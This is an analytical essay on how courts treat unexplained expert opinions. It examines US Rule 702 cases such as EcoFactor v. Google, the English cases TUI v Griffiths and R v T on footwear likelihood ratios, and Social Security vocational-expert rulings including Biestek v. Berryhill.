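The 2023 amendment wrote the burden of proof into the rule and addressed overclaiming. It replaced the requirement that the expert "has reliably applied" the method with a requirement that the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of it. A fingerprint examiner might compare two prints carefully and then claim to be certain they match, although the method sometimes produces false matches. If studies put that error rate at 2%, the examiner could report the match and the rate, but could not claim certainty. The licensing board objected to the pilot-avoidance estimate on similar grounds.

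Concern about forensic evidence helped produce this change. In Judicature, the committee's reporter recalls that Eric Lander, then working on a review for the President's science advisers, asked for a committee note on forensic testimony. When Lander learned that notes can only accompany amendments, he asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 as an excuse to write one. The reporter said it could not.

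Federal judges can turn to the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for help with unfamiliar methods, though it does not bind them. Its fourth edition appeared in 2025.

### Rule 705 and the order of testimony

Rule 705 is consistent with all this because it concerns only the order in which the jury hears the evidence. Unless the judge orders otherwise, an expert may state an opinion, and the reasons for it, without first testifying to the underlying facts or data. Carlson could have begun with "a defect caused this blowout". Lawyers therefore don't have to recite every assumed fact before they ask for an opinion, but the other side can still demand the facts and data in cross-examination.

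The other side should know the reasons for an expert's opinion before trial. In civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26 requires experts hired for the lawsuit to sign a report that gives every opinion, the basis and reasons for it, and the facts or data they considered. Opposing lawyers can then question the expert in a deposition and ask the judge to exclude the opinion. A party that withholds the required information may lose the right to use the expert. Criminal cases have their own disclosure rule. In *Kumho Tire*, most of what Carlson could not explain came out in depositions, years before any jury would have heard him.

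These protections depend on the opposing party using them. The committee says in the 2023 note that judges need not make a finding of reliability when nobody objects. If nobody asks about the basis for the opinion in cross-examination either, Rule 705 allows the opinion to remain in evidence without that basis being explained.

### EcoFactor v. Google

EcoFactor, which owns a patent on smart thermostats, sued Google in 2020 over its Nest thermostats. EcoFactor's damages expert, David Kennedy, testified that three other companies had agreed to pay EcoFactor a certain rate per unit and that Google should pay the same. The jury awarded about $20 million. In May 2025 the full Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, voted eight to two to order a new trial on damages. Chief Judge Moore (2025) explained in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* why the trial judge should have excluded Kennedy's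 claim about the three companies.

All three licensees had paid lump sums to settle lawsuits. Their licences mentioned the rate only as what EcoFactor "believes is a reasonable royalty", and two also stated that the lump sum was not based on sales. EcoFactor's chief executive testified that the sums came from multiplying the rate by past and projected sales, but no one at the company, including him, had seen the sales figures. Without those figures, a lump sum is consistent with any rate. A payment of $1 million could be $1 on each of a million thermostats or $4 on each of 250,000. Moore quoted the *ipse dixit* passage from *Joiner*.

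The trial judge had given no reasons for admitting Kennedy's testimony beyond telling Google that it could cross-examine him. Moore wrote that an unexplained ruling may be an abuse of discretion, so judges, like experts, can be faulted for not explaining their conclusions.

Judge Stark agreed that judges should exclude an expert whose own evidence unquestionably contradicts him, but he thought this evidence was open to dispute. The denial in one licence covered only whether the rate was reasonable, so the company might have used it anyway. Judge Reyna cited emails suggesting that another company had accepted the rate. The majority considered such evidence irrelevant because Kennedy had not relied on it. An expert's opinion has to stand on the basis the expert gave for it, and a lawyer can't support it later with better evidence from elsewhere in the file. This is the most important part of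 the ruling for unexplained ratings, because a company may find good reasons for a rating that had nothing to do with how its expert reached it.

On 20 October 2025, the Supreme Court refused to hear EcoFactor's appeal (IPWatchdog, *SCOTUS Passes on Chance to Rein in CAFC’s Heightened Evidentiary Standard*, 2025). EcoFactor had argued that the appeal judges reweighed the evidence and replaced the jury's judgement with their own.

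### Courts that still leave weak foundations to the jury

The court in *EcoFactor* applied the older text, which was in force when the trial judge ruled, and said that the 2023 amendment had not changed the standard in substance. The case therefore does not clearly show what the amendment achieved.

Other appeal courts have changed their language more clearly. *Amended Rule 702 in 2025* (Mickus, 2025) surveys their rulings. The Ninth Circuit used to tell judges to apply the rule with a "liberal thrust" favouring admission, but in *Engilis v. Monsanto* it said there is no presumption in favour of admitting an expert. The Fifth and Eighth Circuits had treated the factual basis of an opinion as generally a matter for the jury, and both now accept that an inadequate basis justifies exclusion. Mickus, a defence lawyer who co-chairs a campaign group's committee on Rule 702, acknowledges that these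 courts did not explicitly overrule their earlier decisions. He counts rulings and not outcomes, so his survey can't show how many more experts judges now exclude.

The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in August 2025. Lee Ann Sommerville had sued Union Carbide and another company over ethylene oxide, a chemical she said increased her risk of cancer. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the appeal judges criticised the trial judge for probing too far into the facts behind an expert's opinions. They repeated an older statement that questions about an opinion's factual basis affect its weight, not its admissibility. The circuit's chief judge dissented, and Mickus found that trial judges in Maryland and South Carolina were following the majority within weeks.

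Union Carbide and Covestro asked the Supreme Court to review the case, claiming in their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the First and Fourth Circuits disagreed with five others. Sommerville replied that there was "no fissure" between the circuits, according to Law360's *Mealey's Daubert* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *Union Carbide v. Sommerville* (2026) records that the Court declined to hear the case on 26 May 2026. A jury in Maryland may therefore still hear an opinion with a thin factual basis that a judge in California would exclude.

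The Federal Circuit is still divided. In *Barry v. DePuy Synthes*, a patent case about spinal treatment, the trial judge excluded two experts mid-trial. Stark, who had dissented in *EcoFactor*, wrote for a 2–1 majority, and a judge from the *EcoFactor* majority dissented, according to Mondaq's *A Recent Federal Circuit Decision Has Clouded the District Court’s Gatekeeping Role*. The Second Circuit takes a middle position in *Rutledge v. Walgreen*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* summarises it as requiring judges to exclude testimony outside the bounds of legitimate scientific debate, but not to pick the winner of a debate within them.

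### Does the test exclude sound tacit knowledge?

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that we can know more than we can tell. A tyre examiner may recognise an abused tyre as reliably as most people recognise a face, and be just as unable to explain how. If judges demand an explanation, they may favour articulate experts over accurate ones. Excluding an expert can end a case, as it did for the Carmichaels when the court excluded Carlson's testimony. In a civil trial they needed to show only that a defect was more likely than not, so even an examiner who was right three times in four could have helped them.

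Neither the judge nor the jury can tell an examiner who is right three times in four from one who is guessing, because both examiners would say "defect" with the same confidence. Breyer's opinion leaves room for skills that people can't put into words. For a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, he suggests asking whether others in the field would accept the way the tester prepares. A judge can also ask how often an engineer's experience-based method has been wrong.

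Someone could have tested Carlson this way. According to an affidavit before the Court, tyre engineers visually examine experimental test tyres. Suppose a tester tossed a coin for each of 20 tyres to decide whether to overdeflect it, then gave Carlson the worn tyres and asked which had been overdeflected. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Carlson could have passed without explaining any of his judgements, but the result would help the Carmichaels only if the test tyres were as worn and as ambiguous as theirs.

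This reply works better for tyres than for rare accidents, where there may be nothing to test the expert on. It also leaves out the cost of testing. A manufacturer can afford to overdeflect tyres on purpose and may already have the data, while an injured family may struggle to pay for one expert. Judges could reduce that imbalance by accepting modest tests, but a family that can't afford any test would still have only the expert's word to rely on.

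### Where Rule 702 does not reach

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. States have their own rules of evidence, and their judges also disagree about which questions affect whether testimony is admissible and which affect only its weight. Law360 reports that a Florida appeal court reinstated a roofing expert because the trial judge had considered the weight of the evidence and not just the expert's qualifications, methodology and conclusions. A proposed federal Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to some machine-generated evidence.

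Rule 702 formally applies when a federal judge sits without a jury, but judges often apply it loosely in these trials. Because there is no jury to mislead, they can hear doubtful expert testimony and discount it later, much as the licensing board did with the pilot-avoidance estimate.

Federal agencies generally don't have to follow the rules of evidence at their hearings, so an expert there may give a figure that a federal court would exclude if challenged. Vocational experts do this when they estimate job numbers in Social Security cases.

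## Two English cases on unreasoned and undisclosed expert opinion

A United States federal court can leave an unexplained opinion in evidence if nobody objects to it. English civil courts may go further and accept a thinly explained opinion as proof, because a party that does not challenge the opinion at trial can lose the right to argue that its reasons were inadequate. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this in *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023), a dispute over a holidaymaker's stomach upset. But in *R v T* (2010), the Court of Appeal quashed a murder conviction partly because a footwear examiner had not disclosed the calculation behind the word "moderate".

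### Professor Pennington's report

Peter Griffiths began an all-inclusive hotel holiday in Turkey on 2 August 2014. He fell ill on the evening of 4 August, started to recover, and became unwell again on 10 August. A hospital diagnosed acute gastroenteritis and reported several parasites and viruses in a stool sample. He had eaten all his meals at the hotel except a Burger King meal at Birmingham airport and part of a meal in the local town on 7 August. He sued the tour operator, TUI, and had to prove that the hotel's food or drink had more likely than not caused his illness.

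Griffiths's expert, the microbiologist Hugh Pennington, explained why the cause was probably not amoebic dysentery, which usually starts gradually, almost always causes bloody diarrhoea and most often takes two to four weeks to appear. He thought it improbable that Griffiths had caught two viruses and the parasite giardia at once, and he considered giardia by far the most likely of the pathogens found. He then listed incubation periods of 1 to 14 days for giardia (7 on average), 3 days on average for campylobacter, and 12 to 72 hours for one kind of E. coli. In the next sentence he concluded that the illnesses probably came from the hotel.

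Another microbiologist could check Pennington's reasons for ruling out dysentery, but not how he concluded from the incubation periods that the hotel was the source. Griffiths ate at the airport shortly before his first hotel meals, so the timing could hardly show which food had made him ill. If giardia caused the first illness after its average incubation period of seven days, he caught it before he left home. The E. coli fitted the first illness better, but the stool tests had found no bacteria.

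In English civil cases, a party can put written questions to the other side's expert. TUI asked Pennington what facts he had relied on for his view of the cause. He replied that he had considered the symptoms, the possible microbes, how common they were in Turkey, how they spread, their incubation periods and the length of the stay. His explanation of the link to the hotel reached only the second degree.

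### How three courts treated the report

TUI obtained a report from its own microbiologist but chose not to use it. The company missed the deadline for another expert's evidence, called no witnesses, and did not ask to cross-examine Pennington. Griffiths's lawyers received TUI's detailed criticisms on the afternoon before the trial in June 2019.

Judge Truman, who tried the case, believed Griffiths and his wife but dismissed the claim. She could not find "a clear train of logic" between the incubation periods and the start of the illness. Pennington had not explained why he discounted the airport meal or the meal in town, or why the second bout was more likely to be a relapse than a new infection.

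In 2020 a High Court judge, Martin Spencer, reversed her decision. He held that a judge should only check that an uncontested expert report meets minimum standards, and should not weigh it. He took these standards from Practice Direction 35, which governs expert reports in English civil cases. Experts must state their qualifications, the material they relied on, the facts and instructions behind their opinion, who carried out any tests, and any reservations about the conclusion. Where opinions differ, they must also summarise the range and give reasons for their own view. Martin Spencer did not think experts had to set out their reasoning otherwise. He would have rejected a one-sentence report that gave only a conclusion, but he thought Pennington had gone a long way towards substantiating his.

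The Court of Appeal restored the trial judge's decision in 2021 by two to one. Lady Justice Asplin found no rule requiring a judge to accept an unchallenged report. She saw nothing unfair in saving criticisms for closing submissions, as long as nobody attacked the expert's honesty. The court also held that experts cannot demand a chance to repair gaps in their own reports, in a passage quoted by Falcon Chambers, a set of barristers. Lord Justice Bean dissented and called TUI's approach "litigation by ambush".

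### The duty to challenge a witness

All five Supreme Court justices sided with Bean. Lord Hodge, who wrote the judgment, held that a party in a civil case must generally cross-examine a witness on any important point it wants the judge to reject. This is the rule in *Browne v Dunn*, an 1893 libel case. Asplin had confined it to attacks on a witness's honesty, but Hodge held that it also covers attacks on an expert's reasoning. The rule protects witnesses, who may have a good answer, and the party that called them. It also helps the judge, who needs that answer to assess the evidence.

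The rule is flexible, and Hodge listed seven situations in which it may not apply:

1. The point is insignificant or a side issue.
2. The evidence of fact is so incredible that an explanation would make no difference.
3. The expert makes a bold assertion without any reasoning.
4. The report contains an obvious mistake, such as a contradiction.
5. The facts differ from those on which the expert relied.
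6. The expert has already had a fair chance to answer the criticism, for example in reply to written questions.
7. The report fails to comply with Practice Direction 35, depending on how serious the failure is.

Under the third exception, a party can ignore a bare assertion throughout the trial and still attack it in closing. But Hodge said that inadequate reasoning is not the same as no reasoning, and he considered Pennington's "terse" report far from a bare assertion. The tank engineer's rating of "low" would fall within the exception. It might not if she had also listed the factors she considered, because Hodge singled out two answers as important to Pennington's reasoning, and one of them was a similar list. English law therefore protects at least some opinions that reach only the second degree.

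### Kennedy v Cordia and the "worthless" assertion

Hodge took his view of bare assertions from the UK Supreme Court's *Kennedy v Cordia (Services) LLP* (2016), a Scottish case he had decided with Lord Reed and three other justices. Tracey Kennedy, a home carer in Glasgow, injured her wrist when she slipped on an icy path. A 2005 risk assessment had classed such falls as "harmful" but "highly unlikely", which made the risk "tolerable" and implied that no further precautions were necessary. Carers then reported an average of four such accidents a year, with 16 in 2010. Whether four a year is "highly unlikely" depends on how many carers there were and how many journeys they made.

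Kennedy's expert, former factory inspector Lenford Greasly, criticised the "tolerable" rating. He argued that the employer could have supplied anti-slip attachments for shoes, and cited published research and examples of employers that already did so. The first judge relied on his evidence and found the employer liable, but CMS's *The role of the expert witness in litigation* recounts that an appeal court ruled the evidence inadmissible. The Supreme Court disagreed and used the case to set out what experts must do.

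An expert must explain the basis of any evidence that is not personal observation or sensation, and the justices called an unsupported assertion "worthless". They quoted an earlier Scottish judge, Lord Prosser, who said that "what carries weight is the reasoning, not the conclusion". Samuels, in *The expert witness as seen by the Supreme Court*, notes that the same principles apply in England. "Worthless" is a little too strong as a statement about probability. In the tank example, a bare "low" from an engineer of unknown quality still reduced the chance that the tank was unsafe from 20% to 13%. The word makes more sense as a rule for judges, who have to decide whether an opinion is sound and can't do so without reasons.

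*Kennedy* also quoted a South African judge who thought that an expert opinion given without reasons might help a court if nobody contested it. In *Griffiths*, Hodge doubted this, unless the other side could be taken to have admitted the conclusion. A court can therefore accept an uncontested opinion with thin reasoning, but will seldom accept one with no reasoning at all.

Hodge also rejected Martin Spencer's view that an expert's report need not contain reasoning, citing official guidance that tells experts to put their summary "after the reasoning". That guidance is weak support for a legal duty to give reasons, and *Kennedy* is much better support.

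### Why Griffiths won

The Supreme Court then assessed the evidence for itself and found that Griffiths had proved his case. Hodge thought Pennington had simply compared the many meals at the hotel with the few elsewhere. Nobody had contradicted the couple's evidence of poor hygiene at the hotel, and there was no such evidence about either restaurant.

Pennington had never put the comparison as plainly as this. If Griffiths had eaten 15 meals at the hotel and two elsewhere before his second bout, and every meal carried the same risk, the probability that the hotel was the source would be 15/17, or 88%. The two other meals would each have to be 7.5 times as risky as a hotel meal to bring this down to 50%. This calculation ignores meals at home before the holiday, which matter if giardia can take two weeks to cause symptoms.

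Hodge's reading was generous. He worked mainly from Pennington's own answers, but a judge who completes an expert's reasoning may produce a better argument than the expert had. In *EcoFactor v. Google*, by contrast, the American judges refused to support an expert's opinion with evidence that the expert had not relied on.

Asplin said that the trial judge had not found that Pennington was wrong, only that his report was insufficient to prove the claim. Bean called this hair-splitting and Hodge agreed. The distinction is real and deserved more attention, because a judge can be unpersuaded by a claim without believing the opposite, and the burden of proof depends on that. But it doesn't answer the complaint about fairness, since Pennington lost the chance to explain himself either way.

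TUI was worried that the ruling would make small claims expensive to defend. Hodge replied that a defendant can put its criticisms to the expert in focused written questions. TUI might have asked why Pennington blamed the hotel for an illness that began after two days if giardia takes seven days on average to cause symptoms. A poor answer could have brought the case within the sixth exception, and TUI could then have criticised the report without cross-examining Pennington.

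### The calculation behind "moderate"

TUI could see the gaps in Pennington's report but chose not to ask about them, whereas the defence in *R v T* could not ask about the footwear examiner's calculation because his reports did not mention it.

Someone had left footwear marks at a murder scene, and police found a pair of Nike trainers in T's house after his arrest. The examiner, Mr Ryder of the Forensic Science Service, testified that there was "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the view that the trainers had made the marks. According to *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part I)* (2012), he reached this rating by estimating, for each of four features, what share of other shoes would match the marks. He assumed that T's own shoes would certainly match, so each likelihood ratio was 1 divided by that share.

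| Feature | Where the figure came from | Share of other shoes that would match | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole pattern | Forensic Science Service database | 20% | 5 |
| Size | Sales data gave 3%, which Ryder raised to 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Wear | Ryder's estimate | 50% | 2 |
| Damage | Ryder's view that it added almost nothing | 100% | 1 |
| All four combined | Multiplication | 1% | 100 |

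The service had a scale for turning ratios into words, on which 10 to 100 counted as "moderate support". Ryder mentioned neither the numbers nor the scale in his three reports or his testimony. He later said he had used the figures to confirm an opinion based substantially on his experience.

A ratio of 100 is at the top of the "moderate" range, so his undisclosed adjustment for size decided the category. He had raised 3% to 10% because the marks did not reveal the exact size of the shoe. If he had left it at 3%, the combined ratio would have been about 333, which is "moderately strong" on the scale. Like the tank engineer, he changed an input by judgement and recorded only a word in his report, though his change favoured the accused.

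Overstating the ratio would have affected the wording less. Suppose T's shoes had worn further before the police found them, so that they had only a 50% chance of matching the marks so well. The ratio would fall to 50, which is still "moderate". The evidence would have fallen below that range only if Ryder had overstated the ratio more than tenfold.

The word was also too broad to tell jurors how far to change their minds, because Ryder would have used it for a ratio of 10 as well as a ratio of 100. If a juror started with odds of 1 to 10 that T's trainers made the marks, a ratio of 10 would raise those odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. A ratio of 100 would raise them to 10 to 1, or 91%.

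The jury did hear other figures, which made the match look far rarer than Ryder's own calculation did. Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, report that Ryder said under cross-examination that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with this sole pattern. He compared that with about 300 million pairs of sports shoes sold in the United Kingdom over seven years. On those figures, the pattern appears on roughly 0.26% of shoes, not the database's 20%, which would raise the combined ratio from 100 to about 7,600. These results are only rough because the two figures cover different periods.

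### What the Court of Appeal decided

After the trial, Professor Allan Jamieson reviewed Ryder's working papers for the defence and found the formula beside the words "mod evidence". *Commentary on the case of R v T on footwear mark evidence* (2011), from Jamieson's organisation, the Forensic Institute, says that only a close examination of the case files could have revealed the formula. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in October 2010 and ordered a retrial.

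The judges held that it was "simply wrong in principle" for an expert's report not to explain how the expert reached the conclusion. The Criminal Procedure Rules already required experts to give details of the information they had relied on. According to *If the Shoe Fits, You Must Not Calculate It (Part II)* (2012), the court concluded that cross-examination on the figures could have changed the outcome of the trial. The court did not blame Ryder personally, because the service had trained him to work this way.

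The court also objected to the formula itself. The service's database held only 8,122 shoes, while people in Britain buy some 42 million a year. The national sales figures left out counterfeits and shoes sold by one large chain. Nobody had measured how fashion and local availability affect what people wear. The judges concluded that footwear examiners should not use likelihood ratios or other formulas to reach their opinions. An examiner could say that a shoe "could have made" a mark, and could use experience to go further, for instance if the size or pattern was unusual. But the examiner should not call such an opinion "scientific". The digest *T, Regina v* adds that the examiner must still set out and explain the factors used.

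The holding on disclosure is consistent with *Griffiths*, because both results depended partly on whether the other side had a fair chance to test the opinion. TUI had that chance and didn't take it, whereas T's lawyers didn't know what there was to test. But Hodge expressly left criminal procedure aside, so *Griffiths* does not mean that a prosecution expert's thinly explained report would be sufficient if the defendant failed to cross-examine.

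### The statisticians' objection

Many forensic scientists, statisticians and lawyers signed a position statement on how experts should evaluate evidence. *Evidence evaluation* (2011) expands on it and warns that readers could take *R v T* as a rejection of logical principles for interpreting evidence. Redmayne and his co-authors, two lawyers, a statistician and a forensic scientist, welcomed the demand for disclosure but thought the court had discouraged the method that makes disclosure most useful. When an examiner gives each feature its own ratio, a second examiner can check the ratios one at a time. Without numbers, two examiners may use "moderate" and "very strong" for the same strength of evidence.

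They were especially critical of "could have made". The phrase is true of every shoe that matches, however common, and jurors may assume that the prosecution would mention it only if it meant more. They compared it with the case of Barry George, convicted of shooting the television presenter Jill Dando. Investigators had found a particle of firearm residue in his pocket. It later emerged that the particle was equally likely to be there whether or not he had fired the gun, a likelihood ratio of 1. An expert could still truthfully have said that the particle "could have come" from the gun.

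The size of the database was a poor reason for rejecting Ryder's figures. If the 20% came from a random sample of 8,122 shoes, the sampling error would be less than one percentage point either way, and the likelihood ratio for the pattern would stay between about 4.8 and 5.2. It is harder to tell whether the sample represents the right people. Redmayne and colleagues argue that a database of suspects' shoes may be a better comparison than national sales, because the best-selling shoes are not the ones that most often leave marks at crime scenes.

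*Part II* also objects that if an examiner lacks the data to estimate how common a match is, it's hard to see how they can say anything useful about whether a particular shoe made the mark. Experience is also data, but only the examiner can consult it. If an examiner had relied on experience alone, Jamieson would have found no formula in the working papers.

### The defence of the ruling

The Forensic Institute, which had helped to prepare T's case, denies that the court banned likelihood ratios. It argues that the judges had two specific complaints: nobody had told the trial court about the method, and the data could not support the calculation. The judges wrote that if reliable statistics existed, a court would have to consider how to use likelihood ratios and explain them to a jury. Jamieson added that nobody had established how much wear an examiner should tolerate before ruling a shoe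 out. Ryder's 50% figure for wear is the clearest example of a number that was not based on data.

Ward (2016), in *Expert Evidence, “Naked Statistics” and Standards of Proof*, points out that with weak data of this kind, the true share of matching shoes could be higher or lower than Ryder thought. A court therefore can't correct for poor data just by treating the evidence as slightly weaker, and has a reason to want the data improved.

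These arguments justify the court's distrust of the inputs, but they don't justify preferring an opinion without inputs. Ryder could have disclosed the 50%, called it his own estimate and shown the ratios for 30% and 80%. With his other figures unchanged, those ratios are about 167 and 63, so the jury would have learned that his guess about wear could change the category the ratio fell into.

The Court of Appeal considered footwear marks again in *R v South* (2011). *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) reads that decision as allowing an expert to use the verbal equivalent of a likelihood ratio without a precise number, as long as they do not call it "scientific". An examiner can therefore still say "moderate", which makes the disclosure requirement more important.

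### What the Forensic Science Regulator now expects

In *R v T*, the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for England and Wales, supported the use of likelihood ratios, but the judges did not accept that the approach suited every field. The Regulator's standards have continued to move towards likelihood ratios, as have standards in Europe. ENFSI (2024), a guideline for forensic institutes, bases evaluation in all forensic disciplines on a likelihood ratio, which can draw on expert knowledge as well as data.

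The Forensic Science Regulator's *Annual Report 2018* refers to four principles that a British association of forensic providers published in 2009: balance, logic, robustness and transparency. Balance means considering the evidence under both the prosecution's and the defence's account. Logic means giving the probability of the evidence under each account, not the probability that the account is true. A robust opinion can withstand scrutiny, and a transparent one shows how the expert reached it. Ryder's private calculation did well on balance and logic, though people still disagree about its robustness. His reports failed on transparency.

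An Act of Parliament has required the Regulator to publish a code of practice since 2021. The current version, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), came into force on 2 October 2025, and section 31 covers the reporting of results and opinions. The accompanying guidance, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities interpretation and communication*, applies to practitioners whether or not they consider themselves expert witnesses. Digital Forensics Magazine's *DFM Briefing on the UK Forensic Science Regulator Guidance [GUI-0004]* lists likelihood ratios and bias control among the guidance's subjects. The code binds both prosecution and defence experts, according to the CPS's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator’s Code*, which tells prosecutors to treat compliance as a mark of reliability. But compliance does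 not override the Court of Appeal, so a footwear examiner who follows the guidance and reports a likelihood ratio may still have to explain to a judge why the data are now good enough.

The Forensic Science Regulator's *Development of evaluative opinions* also encourages better data sets and proficiency trials that calibrate experts. In such a trial, footwear examiners could compare marks with shoes when the organisers know which shoe made each mark. If "moderate" stands for a ratio between 10 and 100, examiners should choose it at least ten times as often when the shoe made the mark as when a different shoe did.

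## Job estimates from undisclosed data in Social Security hearings

Experts in American disability hearings estimate how many jobs a disabled person could still do, and the government can deny benefits based on that estimate. Unlike the footwear examiner, whose calculation a defence expert eventually found in his working papers, these experts may never show anyone their working papers. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court declined to rule that such an estimate is always inadequate when the expert withholds the data behind it.

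The Social Security Administration pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. An administrative law judge employed by the agency hears disputed claims and evaluates them in five steps. By the fifth step, the claimant has shown that he can't return to his old job, and the agency must then prove that other jobs he could do exist in significant numbers in the national economy. The hearing is informal, and the judge usually asks a vocational expert how many such jobs exist. The expert is a job-placement specialist who testifies under contract to the agency.

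### Why nobody can look the number up

The agency classifies work using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which the Department of Labor last revised in 1991. It describes each job but does not give the number of people doing it. The government's employment statistics give numbers only for much broader groups of jobs. A claimant, Brault, told the Second Circuit that the dictionary had nearly 13,000 titles, compared with about 1,000 in the statistical system. One group, which covers inspectors, testers, sorters, samplers and weighers, contains 782 of the dictionary's titles.

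An expert therefore has to decide what share of a group's jobs belongs to each title. Some divide the total equally, which is easy to explain but almost certainly wrong, because it assumes that every title has the same number of jobs. Others use commercial software, their own surveys, or their experience of the labour market.

### The surveys in Biestek

Michael Biestek had worked as a carpenter and labourer on construction sites until he developed a spinal disease, hepatitis C and depression. He claimed benefits from October 2009. At his hearing in July 2015, the vocational expert Erin O'Callaghan testified that someone with his limitations could work as a bench assembler or a sorter, and that the country had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs.

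Biestek's lawyer asked where the numbers came from. O'Callaghan cited the Bureau of Labor Statistics and her "own individual labor market surveys". He asked to see the surveys, and she said they were part of her confidential client files. He suggested removing the clients' names. The judge intervened to say she would not have to produce the files in any form, and the lawyer asked nothing more about the basis for those two numbers.

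The judge awarded benefits from May 2013, when Biestek turned fifty and his age counted in his favour. The judge relied on O'Callaghan's job estimates to deny benefits for the three and a half years before that.

O'Callaghan's estimate reached only the second degree of explanation. She named two sources but did not say how many employers she had surveyed, what she had asked them, or how she had derived 240,000 from their answers.

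### What the majority decided

A federal court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. The Supreme Court describes this as "more than a mere scintilla" and says the threshold is not high. Biestek argued that an expert's testimony can never meet it if she refuses a request for her data. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, had followed such a rule since 2002.

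Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, began with Biestek's concession that an expert's testimony can be substantial evidence without the underlying data if nobody asks for them. Kagan imagined an expert with excellent credentials and a history of sound testimony, who explains that she surveyed a range of employers and extrapolated from their answers by a well-accepted method. The expert answers every question, and nothing else in the record contradicts her. In Kagan's view, a reasonable person could believe this expert, and her testimony would not change if she declined to hand over the surveys because removing private details would take too long.

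Biestek replied that an expert's refusal to share the data suggests she has something to hide and makes cross-examination useless. Kagan agreed that both can happen, but not that they always do. A lawyer without the data can still ask where an expert got her information and how she analysed it. Kagan concluded that courts should decide case by case, although she thought producing the data would be best practice.

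An expert's refusal to share data can make the testimony less credible, even though Kagan is right that it leaves the testimony itself unchanged. Suppose 80% of experts have sound surveys, and that experts with sound surveys refuse to show them 30% of the time while those with poor surveys refuse 90% of the time. A refusal then lowers the chance that the surveys are sound from 80% to 57%. But if judges never require disclosure and nearly every expert routinely refuses, a refusal is almost no evidence of poor surveys. This difference supports Kagan's case-by-case approach and shows why the expert's reason for refusing matters. O'Callaghan's reason was weak because nobody explained why she couldn't remove the names.

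The majority did not decide whether O'Callaghan's own testimony was good enough. Biestek had asked only for a rule covering every case, so he lost when the justices rejected it.

### The dissents

Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Ginsburg, thought the Court should have decided the case in front of it. The Bureau's statistics were not specific enough to supply the expert's numbers, so if the numbers had a source, it must have been the surveys. For all anyone could tell, he wrote, the figures "may have come out of a hat". He pointed out that the agency had begun hiring vocational experts after a 1960 ruling that a hearing examiner could not rely on his own speculation about jobs. If an expert need not support her figures, the agency can still rely on speculation, as long as it comes from a contractor rather than an employee.

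Justice Sotomayor dissented separately and put more of the blame on the administrative law judge, who had cut off the questioning despite a Social Security judge's duty to develop the facts on both sides. Sotomayor accepted that an expert may have legitimate reasons to keep records private. In that case the agency could fully describe the data and the method, which would raise the estimate to the third degree.

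Biestek's lawyer at the hearing could have done more. At oral argument in the Supreme Court, Ginsburg observed that he had asked for the material but had not then cross-examined the expert. Biestek's advocate answered that there had been some cross-examination, but that nobody could ask meaningful questions about the surveys without seeing them. That overstates the difficulty, because it would have been useful to ask how many employers O'Callaghan had surveyed, and O'Callaghan could have answered without naming a client.

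### "Weighting" in Brace v. Saul

Aaron Brace injured himself at work in 2013 and had back and neck pain. A vocational expert estimated that about 140,000 jobs in four occupations remained open to him, and Brace's lawyer asked how the expert had reached that number. Chief Judge Sykes's opinion in *Brace v. Saul* (2020) reproduces the expert's attempts to explain the estimate.

The expert said he began with the official total for a statistical group and looked at the job titles in that group. He then applied a "weighting" based on "an understanding of how those jobs are performed". When the lawyer asked how the weighting worked, the expert said he relied on "my information that I have" about how often people do the jobs, and allocated the total by "weighting or re-weighting". He added that there was no specific calculation.

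The administrative law judge saw some merit in the lawyer's objection but accepted the figure of 140,000 jobs, reasoning that plenty would remain even with a large margin of error. The Seventh Circuit disagreed and sent the case back for a new hearing. Judge Sykes called the expert's answer "entirely unilluminating" and accused the agency of a "trust me" approach. The two sides disagreed about whether the expert had divided the jobs equally.

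The administrative law judge's reasoning resembles a sensitivity test, which would have been a good answer if anyone had known how large the error could be. At least 70,000 jobs would remain if the estimate were off by no more than a factor of two, but there might be only 140 if it could be off by a factor of a thousand. Readers can't tell which error range is right when the method is unexplained.

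### Withheld data and unexplained methods

According to Sykes, Brace's expert had none of the signs of reliability that Kagan gave her hypothetical expert. The hypothetical expert described her method but kept her data private, which is the third degree. Brace's expert used public data but could not describe how he had divided them, which is only the second degree.

There is good reason to treat undisclosed data differently from an undisclosed method. If a lawyer knows that an expert surveyed 40 employers in one city, he can argue that she had no basis for a national estimate, even if he never sees their answers. But if she combined official statistics using weights she doesn't disclose, he can't tell whether her estimate of 140,000 jobs follows from them, even if he has every statistic. Still, even when an expert describes her method, someone has to see the surveys to find false or badly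 recorded data.

The distinction is much less convincing as an account of the two real cases. O'Callaghan withheld her data and did not explain her method either. Brace's expert said more than she did about how he reached his number. The outcomes differed mainly because the judges faced different questions. Biestek asked the Supreme Court for a rule about all experts, while Brace asked the Seventh Circuit about one expert whose method his lawyer had specifically challenged.

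Later Seventh Circuit rulings make it harder to tell which estimates the court will accept. In *Ruenger v. Kijakazi* (2022), the judges again rejected an estimate because they could not understand it. The expert denied using the statistical groups, although the survey she cited publishes its figures only by group. She also said that she discarded any estimate that was not within 100 jobs of the figure in a publication that divides jobs equally. For her estimate of 316,000 jobs, this would mean agreement to within about 0.03%. Independent estimates of something so uncertain would hardly ever come that close, and discarding the ones that disagree removes any value the comparison might have had. A separate opinion suggested that experts submit short written summaries of their methods.

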